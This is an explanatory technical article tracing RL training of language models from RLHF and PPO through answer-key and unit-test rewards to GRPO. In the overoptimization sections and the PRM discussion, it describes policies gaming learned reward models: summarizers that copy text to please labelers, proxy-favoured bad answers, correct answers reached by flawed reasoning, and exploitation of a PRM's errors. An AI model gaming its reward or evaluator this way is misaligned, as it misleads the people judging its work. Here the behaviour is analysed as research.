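# From RLHF to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what was kept, replaced and dropped

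## The RLHF pipeline and what it assumed, 2017–2022

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models with a program that scores each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running unit tests. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a neural network fitted to people's choices between alternative responses. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind gave RLHF its modern form in 2017, working with video games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to language models in 2019 and used it in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows instructions. By then RLHF had a fixed pipeline of three training stages and four neural networks, and RLVR began as a series of changes to that pipeline.

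### A language model as a policy

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule, often a random one, for choosing an action in a given state. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a language model as a policy in just this sense. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. One response sampled to its end is a rollout. The reward comes only at the last token, because the thing that people judge is the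 finished text.

Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$. Nobody can differentiate a human judgement with respect to $\theta$, but the policy gradient makes that unnecessary:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

In practice, the trainer samples responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its response's score.

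This estimate is right on average but very noisy. For example, suppose a one-token response has two options, A (reward 11) and B (reward 10), each with probability ½, and $\theta$ is the log-odds of A. The derivative of the log-probability is +½ for A and −½ for B, so a single sample gives a gradient of either 5.5 or −5.0. The mean is the true gradient, 0.25, but the standard deviation is 21 times as large. If we subtract 10.5 from both rewards, either sample gives exactly 0.25.

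The number 10.5 is a baseline. It may depend on the prompt and on the earlier tokens, though not on the action under evaluation, and under that condition it leaves the average gradient alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[b\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\right] = b \sum_a \pi(a) \frac{\nabla \pi(a)}{\pi(a)} = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The natural baseline is the expected future reward from the current state, $V(s_t)$. An action's advantage is the expected future reward after taking it, minus $V(s_t)$. They note that weighting the gradient by the advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible, but this requires an estimate of $V$.

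### Learning the reward

Before RLHF, researchers had trained summarizers against ROUGE, a program that measures word overlap with a reference summary, and translation models against the similar BLEU. Ziegler and colleagues were interested in tasks for which "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". They took their alternative from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, contractors compared pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and chose the better clip. A network learned to predict their choices, and its output served as the reward for two existing policy optimizers, A2C and TRPO. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot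 a backflip.

To turn comparisons into scores, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that works like chess ratings: the difference between two scores determines the probability that one side wins. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$,

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the preference loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices that people made:

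$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A score difference of 0 means either response is equally likely to be preferred, a difference of 1 means the higher-scored response has a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 means it has a 95% chance. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and trainers set it by hand.

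The first results on language were mixed. With 5,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and people preferred the result to the untrained model's output 86 to 88% of the time. With 60,000 comparisons on summarization, they produced what they called "smart copiers", models that copy whole sentences from the source. Labelers liked these summaries, perhaps because looking for copied text is a quick way to check accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models and supervised their labelers much more closely. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised training only.

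"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also tested ROUGE, a programmatic metric, as an alternative to the learned reward. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from a supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback. When summaries were selected for high ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they were selected by the learned reward. These results were good evidence for using a learned reward for summarization in 2020.

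### The three stages of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the RLHF pipeline to prompts customers typed into OpenAI's interface, which were mostly requests to write or brainstorm something.

The opening stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.

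For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a prompt with nine responses yielded 36 pairs. At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass because each response appeared in many pairs. Putting all pairs from one prompt into the same batch element stopped the overfitting. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and started from a language model whose output layer was replaced by one that produces a single number. In a cross-validation test, such models predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The models had little room to improve, since the labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

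The last stage is reinforcement learning, on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, a measure of how far the two distributions have moved apart, and $\beta$ (0.02 for InstructGPT) sets the price of moving. Because the log of a product is a sum of logs, the trainer can charge the penalty token by token:

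$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r_\phi(x,y)$$

Every token pays for its own drift, and the last one also collects the reward model's score.

Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep the text coherent in their style tasks, where labelers judged style rather than coherence.

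The penalized objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a normalizing constant. The ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, and a response that the reference model could never produce stays at probability zero. With $\beta = 0.02$ the reweighting is extreme, though. A reward higher by 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by $e^5$, about 150, and a reward higher by 1 multiplies them by $e^{50}$. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning took about 500 batches, and the small number of updates probably restrained the policy at least as much as $\beta$ did.

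Training lowered the models' scores on some standard benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Raising $\beta$ did not fully reverse the drop and reduced reward considerably. Mixing in ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data worked better. It removed most of the drop, and the final InstructGPT models were trained this way. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-size GPT-3.

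### Inside the PPO step

The optimizer for the last stage was proximal policy optimization (PPO). It needs an advantage for every token, and it gets one from a critic, a network that predicts from a partial response how much reward is still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for the prediction before token $t$. The one-step error of the critic is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

which is positive when a token turned out better than the critic had predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, adds up these errors with decaying weights:

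$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less, and any value below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect. RLHF on language models sets it to 1. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the sum reduces to the total reward that followed minus $V(s_t)$, so a bad critic adds noise but no bias. At $\lambda = 0$, the critic's prediction for the next state replaces all later rewards, which makes the estimate far less noisy but lets the critic's errors bias it.

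PPO's own contribution is a way to reuse data. Rollouts are expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the data come from a policy that no longer exists, and repeated steps tend to wreck the new one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, track the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time,

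$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximize the clipped objective

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\Big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big)\right]$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was, the objective goes flat and that token stops contributing to the gradient. The same happens when a token with a negative advantage has become 20% less likely. The minimum makes the rule one-sided: if a token has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient stays on and pulls it back.

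The supporting experiment used seven simulated robotics tasks, not language tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, though the negative average was due to one task, the half-cheetah. Versions that replaced clipping with a KL penalty scored between 0.62 and 0.74. That penalty measures distance from the previous batch's policy and limits how fast the policy changes, whereas RLHF's penalty measures distance from the reference model and limits the total change. InstructGPT used clipping to limit the speed of change and the reference penalty to limit the total.

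All of this takes four networks in memory:

| Network | What it does | Weights during RL | Size for the largest InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Change | 175 billion |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | Frozen | 175 billion |
| Reward model | Scores the finished response | Frozen | 6 billion |
| Critic | Predicts the remaining reward | Change | 6 billion |

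The critic started training as a copy of the reward model. In the summarization work, the policy, critic and reward model were all the same size. The critic shared no weights with the policy, because early updates to a shared network partly destroyed what it had learned in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model and critic at 6 billion parameters, partly to save computation and partly because training 175-billion-parameter reward models was unstable.

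To see how the parts work together, suppose the policy generates a three-token response, the reward model scores it 1.0, and $\beta = 0.02$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The log-ratios and the critic's predictions are invented.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to reference model | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
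| Error $\delta_t$ | 0.19 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Advantage $\hat{A}_t$ | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

We compute the advantages backwards from the last token. Its advantage is 0.48, token 2's is −0.10 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.36, and token 1's is 0.19 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 0.53. The critic's forecast dropped from 0.60 to 0.50 after token 2, so with $\lambda = 0$ the update would have made that token less likely. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the good final score outweighs this drop, and the update makes the token more likely.

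Suppose a few gradient steps raise the probability of token 1 from 0.20 to 0.26. Its ratio is 1.3, its unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.53 = 0.69 and its clipped term is 1.2 × 0.53 = 0.64. The objective takes the smaller, clipped term, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so token 1 no longer contributes to the gradient. If the probability of token 3 has gone from 0.50 to 0.55, its ratio is 1.1, which is below the limit of 1.2, so its probability keeps rising. The critic also adjusts its three predictions, in the simplest version towards the rewards that followed, which were 0.97, 0.98 and 0.98. InstructGPT did this with 512 responses at a time, in eight minibatches of 64, and used each response once before sampling new ones.

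### Too much of a learned reward

A reward model trained on a few tens of thousands of prompts only approximates the preferences of the people who labeled them, and a policy trained to maximize its scores will exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues showed this by training summarizers with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking people to judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, quality rose at first and then fell, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. At the weakest penalties, its scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

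Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization systematically. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized with both PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

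In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d = a/2b$ and $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Larger proxies had smaller $b$, so their peaks came later and higher. More comparisons helped too, but below about 2,000 of them the proxies hardly beat chance whatever their size. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little: policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula on data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then checked it at $n$ = 60,000, where it still held, which is a stricter test than most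 curve-fitting gets.

One of their examples makes the averages concrete. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes and sharp debris, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. (The best of 30,000, about potholes, scored well again on both. Single questions do not follow the smooth curve.)

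Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses drifting outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns that longer is better, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after that stops helping. This is the standard argument for a KL penalty, and their curves are the best evidence for the danger, but they don't show that the penalty works. The penalty was years older than the paper, and most of the experiments set it to zero. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A higher penalty kept the policy from moving as far, as ending the run early would have done, and left the proxy score more inflated for a given gold score. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

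It is also unclear how far a model can be trusted to stand in for people. The proxies may share blind spots with a gold model of the same design, and the set-up leaves out cases where the labels themselves miss the intention, as with the smart copiers. The rise and fall has appeared elsewhere, however. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and finds that the same RL formula fits the relation between divergence and quality as judged by GPT-4. A plain quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the logarithm in the formula. There is also no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still lists this as an open gap in the original study.

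### What the pipeline took for granted

By 2022 the recipe rested on six assumptions. The papers argue for some of them, and others are implicit in how the experiments were set up.

1. **The reward must be learned.** People can recognize a good summary or a helpful answer but cannot write a program that does, and the programs they had, such as ROUGE, failed under optimization.
2. **The reward can be trusted only near the reference model.** Hence the KL penalty and the frozen second copy of the policy that it requires.
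3. **A critic is needed.** One score at the end of a response of up to 1,000 tokens says little about which tokens earned it. Lower variance requires only a baseline, however, and a baseline need not be a neural network: GRPO, in early 2024, would use the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.
4. **Training starts from SFT.** Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT team both did this. Ziegler and colleagues had started their summarizers straight from the pretrained model, so it was closer to a convention than to a tested requirement.
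5. **Runs are short.** InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 rollouts, about eight per prompt. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3, or less than 2%.
6. **Reinforcement learning refines behaviour that the model already has.** Ouyang and colleagues observed that GPT-3 could already answer questions about code and follow instructions in other languages, given careful enough prompting. RLHF made such behaviour the default, which is what one would expect from an objective whose exact solution is a reweighted reference model.

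## Training on checked answers before 2024

Researchers adopted learned rewards because no program could judge a summary or a helpful reply. But a program can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with an answer key, and it can run code. Researchers were training models on such checks years before the term RLVR existed. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites several reinforcement learning systems from 2017 and 2018 that learned to write programs in small special-purpose languages. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups applied answer keys and unit tests to large language models. Few used the checks as a reward in the RLHF sense; more often, they used them to select training examples or to label data for another neural network.

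### Imitating the answers that check out

The simplest use of an answer key is to let the model attempt each problem, throw away the failures and train on the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, start with a pretrained model, a large set of problems with final answers, and about ten worked examples. Their loop has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with the worked examples and have it write out reasoning and an answer for every problem.
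2. Keep the responses whose final answer matches the key.
3. For each problem it got wrong, put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and ask again. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, keep it and delete the hint, as if the model had needed no help.
4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on everything kept, and go back to step 1 with the result.

Without the hint, a problem that the model never solves would never enter the training set, and the loop would stall. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, STaR reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a five-way multiple-choice test, compared with 68.8% without hints. The same model reached 60.0% when trained to give answers without reasoning, and a GPT-3 model 30 times its size, trained that way, reached 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, STaR raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

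STaR is a type of expert iteration, a reinforcement learning method from 2017 that alternates search with imitation. The search finds better answers than the policy would give on its own, and the policy then learns to produce them directly. For language models, the search can consist of sampling many responses and keeping the correct ones. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, did this at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter model, 96 solutions per GSM8K problem and up to five rounds. Starting from a model prompted with only five worked solutions, they cut the error rate from 41.5% to 23.5%, taking the majority answer of 96 samples. SFT on thousands of human-written solutions, each hundreds of tokens long, gave 22.3%, so training with only a final answer of one to four tokens per problem did nearly as well.

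Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the one-round version. It samples solutions from the model, keeps those with correct answers, and fine-tunes the model on them. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) tried it as a baseline with eight samples per question, and it raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 79.0%. They suspect the gain was small because the model's earlier training data already included examples made in a similar way.

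How far is this from reinforcement learning? Zelikman and colleagues show that their loop, leaving the hints aside, approximates a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Writing $a(y)$ for the final answer in response $y$ and $a^*$ for the key,

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}[a(y) = a^*]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

In filter-and-imitate methods, a wrong answer contributes nothing to the update. Averaged over every possible sample, this makes no difference, since probabilities sum to one and raising the right answers lowers the others. With a handful of samples, it matters a good deal. Suppose the policy gives the right answer A with probability 0.5 and the wrong answers B and C with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the trainer samples only B. Filtering discards the sample, and the policy remains just as likely to repeat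 the mistake. If the trainer instead subtracts a baseline of 0.5, the policy's average reward, B gets an advantage of −0.5. The gradient on the scores that produce the three probabilities is then +0.25 for A, −0.30 for B and +0.05 for C, so B becomes less likely. Filter-and-imitate methods are attractive because they run on ordinary fine-tuning code, without a critic or a reference model.

Models trained on checked answers also learn whatever reasoning precedes a right answer, even if that reasoning is bad. On a question with five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied responses to try to solve more problems made their models worse, because more of the correct answers then came with bad reasoning.

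### Unit tests as a reward

CodeRL does penalize failure. The policy is CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, and the tasks come from APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with about 20 unit tests each. A unit test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should produce. The trainer samples a program, tries to compile it, runs it on the tests and assigns one of four scores:

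$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{the program does not compile} \\ -0.6 & \text{it crashes when run} \\ -0.3 & \text{it runs but fails at least one test} \\ +1.0 & \text{it passes every test} \end{cases}$$

The baseline is the score of a second program $y^b$, which the policy writes by choosing the most probable token at each step. A program that fails a test scores −0.3. If the baseline program passes, subtracting its score of 1.0 gives −1.3, and the failing program becomes less likely. If the baseline program doesn't compile, subtracting its score of −1.0 gives +0.7, and the same failing program becomes more likely. This rewards progress on problems that the model cannot yet solve, but it sometimes reinforces wrong programs.

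One score for a whole program says little about which token broke it, and in Python a single stray space can do so. Le and colleagues therefore trained what they call a critic, though it works differently from the critic in PPO. It is a smaller network that reads the problem and a sampled program and predicts which of the four outcomes will occur. During reinforcement learning, they take the probability $\hat q_\phi(y_t)$ that it assigns, at each token, to the outcome that did occur, and use it to weight that token's update:

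$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y^b)\big) \sum_t \hat q_\phi(y_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

PPO's critic predicts reward and supplies the baseline. CodeRL instead uses the test result of the greedily decoded program as the baseline, and its critic only distributes credit or blame among the tokens. The tests still determine the sign of the update.

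In the ablations, the full method solved 2.20% of the test problems with one program each (pass@1; pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct), compared with 1.62% without the critic and 1.36% without the baseline. Replacing the critic with weights that simply decline along the program gave 1.64%, so the learned weights seem to carry some information.

The gain from reinforcement learning itself was small. CodeT5 solved 2.00% of the test problems after SFT and 2.20% after reinforcement learning combined with continued training on human-written solutions. The difference is about ten of the 5,000 problems and could be noise. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the score to 1.64%, and continued training on human-written solutions alone lowered it to 1.50%. A second model, GPT-Neo, improved from 1.12% to 1.44%. CodeRL's best-known result, 20.98% of problems solved within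 1,000 samples, relied on a procedure that repairs and rewrites programs at test time. Without that procedure, the figure was 17.78%.

*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) kept both the tests and the critic but trained the critic alongside the policy, on the policy's latest programs. It also gave a different reason for using a critic, which is that two programs can pass every test and still differ in quality, and a network that has seen enough programs and tests might learn to tell them apart. This use of a critic has lasted longer than CodeRL's graded scores. In *ExecuCritic* (2026), a program earns 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 otherwise, and a second model, trained on the current policy's output, adds a written critique and a separate score.

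### Ranking answers without a key

In mathematics, the best-known work of the period used answer keys to train neural scorers. A program can grade every response against the key during training, but new problems at test time have no key. If the model produces 100 candidate solutions to such a problem, the scorer chooses among them.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built a verifier, a model that scores solutions, for GSM8K. They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems for only two epochs, because longer training made its solutions less varied. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. For a new problem, the fine-tuned model writes 100 solutions and the system returns the one the verifier scores highest.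 With this method, 6-billion-parameter models slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. *TinyGSM* (2023) used the same method to get small models past 80% on GSM8K, with a verifier trained on only about 7,000 real questions.

Cobbe and colleagues called their scorer a verifier. Later papers call it an outcome reward model (ORM). Given a label $z$, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an ORM usually learns by minimizing

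$$-\big[z \log r_\phi(x,y) + (1-z)\log(1 - r_\phi(x,y))\big]$$

so its output is an estimated probability of being right. Unlike an RLHF reward model, it needs no human comparisons, and its zero point is not arbitrary. Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier make a prediction after every token, which makes it an estimate of future reward from a partial response, the same quantity that PPO's critic estimates.

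An exact rule supplied the labels, but the verifier trained on them was a neural network and could still be wrong. Cobbe and colleagues found that ranking more candidate solutions improved accuracy only up to about 400 candidates. Accuracy then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall with reward models trained on preferences.

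A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution instead of only its end. The usual objective is the same loss summed over the steps, with a label for each. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. Labelers stopped at the first mistake in each solution. The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its probabilities that each step is correct. Using this score to choose among solutions from a GPT-4-based model solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a much harder benchmark of competition problems.

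The large PRM and ORM had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with small models. They labeled the same solutions in three ways, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. Scorers trained on its step labels did best, followed by those trained on its labels for whole solutions and then those trained on the answer check. The answer check passes solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, though the team notes that MATH probably exaggerates this weakness. None of this was reinforcement learning, because the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the scores. The team left that for future work.

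### Learned rewards where a key exists

A learned scorer is harder to justify during training, when the exact check is available. Uesato and colleagues nonetheless tested the idea in 2022, using three versions of expert iteration. In the first, the policy imitated solutions whose final answers matched the answer key. In the second, it imitated whichever of 96 solutions an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highest. In the third, a process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels chose the best of 96 candidates for each step. The error rates below are for one greedy answer per GSM8K problem.

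| Training signal | From a prompted model | From an SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.3% | 41.1% |
| Answer match | 36.4% | 35.0% |
| ORM | 31.5% | 31.2% |
| PRM | not tested | 34.4% |

The outcome reward model (ORM) did better than the answer-match rule that had labeled its training data. Uesato and colleagues suggest that it may be easier for a network to judge whether a step looks right than to work out the answer, so the ORM learns to check steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer-match labels 77% of the time. A policy trained on answer matches can be rewarded for nonsensical reasoning if the final answer is correct. In one of their examples, a solution says that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reaches the correct answer.

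Human raters also looked for mistakes in solutions with right answers. When an outcome reward model (ORM) picked the final solution, training with the ORM's score as the reward, instead of the answer match, reduced the share with a mistake from 12.4% to 5.5%. But the raters disagreed a lot. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to object to a solution, and 22.8% if one objection was enough.

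The comparison is also indirect, because the answer-match runs treated all correct solutions alike, while the ORM runs selected the one the ORM scored highest. Neither used wrong answers as negative examples. The result supports choosing carefully which solutions to imitate, but it doesn't show how well a correctness reward would work in an algorithm like PPO.

Math-Shepherd did use PPO, and it removed the human labelers from process supervision. To label a step, Wang and colleagues had a model finish the solution from that point eight times and compared the eight answers with the key. They defined two labels:

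$$z^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad z^{\text{hard}} = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{at least one } a_j = a^*\big]$$

If two of eight attempts to complete a solution from a given step reach the right answer, the step's soft label is 0.25 and its hard label is 1. The soft label estimates the expected future reward, so a process reward model trained on it would resemble a critic. Math-Shepherd used the hard label because it was easier to train on. Against 160 hand-labeled steps, hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter model were 86% accurate with four attempts per step. More attempts made them less accurate by giving bad steps more chances to reach the right answer by luck.

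They then trained the Mistral model with PPO, rewarding it either at the end of the solution or after every step:

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with the PRM | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The table has no row for PPO rewarded directly by matching answers to the key. Wang and colleagues trained both scorers on labels from the key and then rewarded the policy with the scorers' predictions, so their results don't show whether those predictions were a better reward than the key itself. Before PPO, choosing among 256 solutions to MATH problems by the PRM's score did better than a majority vote, but after PPO it did worse (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scorer no longer being good enough to judge the improved policy. *VeriGate* (2026)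 warns that a policy trained directly on a PRM can exploit its systematic errors, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs bring back, at the level of steps, the gameable reward that RLVR had removed for final answers.

In 2023, the published results gave little reason to drop the learned scorer. Systems that ranked their samples needed one at test time, and ranking produced the largest gains. For Uesato and colleagues' supervised fine-tuned model, ranking with an outcome reward model (ORM) reduced the error rate from 22.3% under majority voting to 14.8%, and adding reinforcement learning on the ORM reduced it only to 12.7%. Models were also often too weak for a correctness reward to provide much signal. Before reinforcement learning, CodeT5 failed on 97% of APPS even with five programs per problem, and Zelikman and colleagues could not get STaR started with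 GPT-2 even on simple addition. Checkable problems were also a small part of what people wanted from language models, and Lightman and colleagues expected easy-to-check answers to become rarer in more complex domains.

The experiments had also never combined a capable model, a reward taken directly from the answer check, and a training method that penalized wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues used a capable model and a simple correctness reward, but their method ignored wrong answers. CodeRL penalized wrong programs, but its model solved only one problem in fifty. Math-Shepherd used a capable model and PPO, but its reward came from a neural network instead of directly from the answer key.

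## GRPO and the removal of the critic, early 2024

Researchers removed the critic from the RLHF pipeline before they removed the reward model. Between October 2023 and February 2024, three teams published algorithms that train a language model without a critic: ReMax, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). ReMax and RLOO came from work on ordinary RLHF with human preferences, and GRPO came from work on mathematics at the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three compute a baseline from the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, so they don't need a network to predict it.

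### What the critic cost

In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. The critic and everything needed to train it took up 46% of GPU memory, while the reward model took up 4%. The reward model needs little more than its weights because it is frozen, but training the critic also requires storing its gradients, the optimizer's running averages and the intermediate results of each pass. InstructGPT had limited this memory use by giving its largest policy a critic about a thirtieth of its size. By 2024 the critic was typically about as large as the policy (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *DeepSeekMath*).

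The critic also has little to learn from. Shao and colleagues note that the reward model usually scores only the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. Suppose the policy writes two solutions that share their first ten lines, but only the first reaches the right answer. The critic is trained on those ten lines once with a high target and once with a low one, and neither target shows where the second solution went wrong. The critic has to learn this from many such cases, while the policy that produces them keeps changing.

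Li and colleagues argue that PPO's critic solves a problem that language models don't have. In a game such as StarCraft II, the same move can lead to different situations, so the result of one game is weak evidence of whether the move was good, and replaying the game is slow. A critic averages over that randomness. When a language model adds a token, the next state is the old text plus the token. The only randomness comes from sampling the policy, and generating another response is fast.

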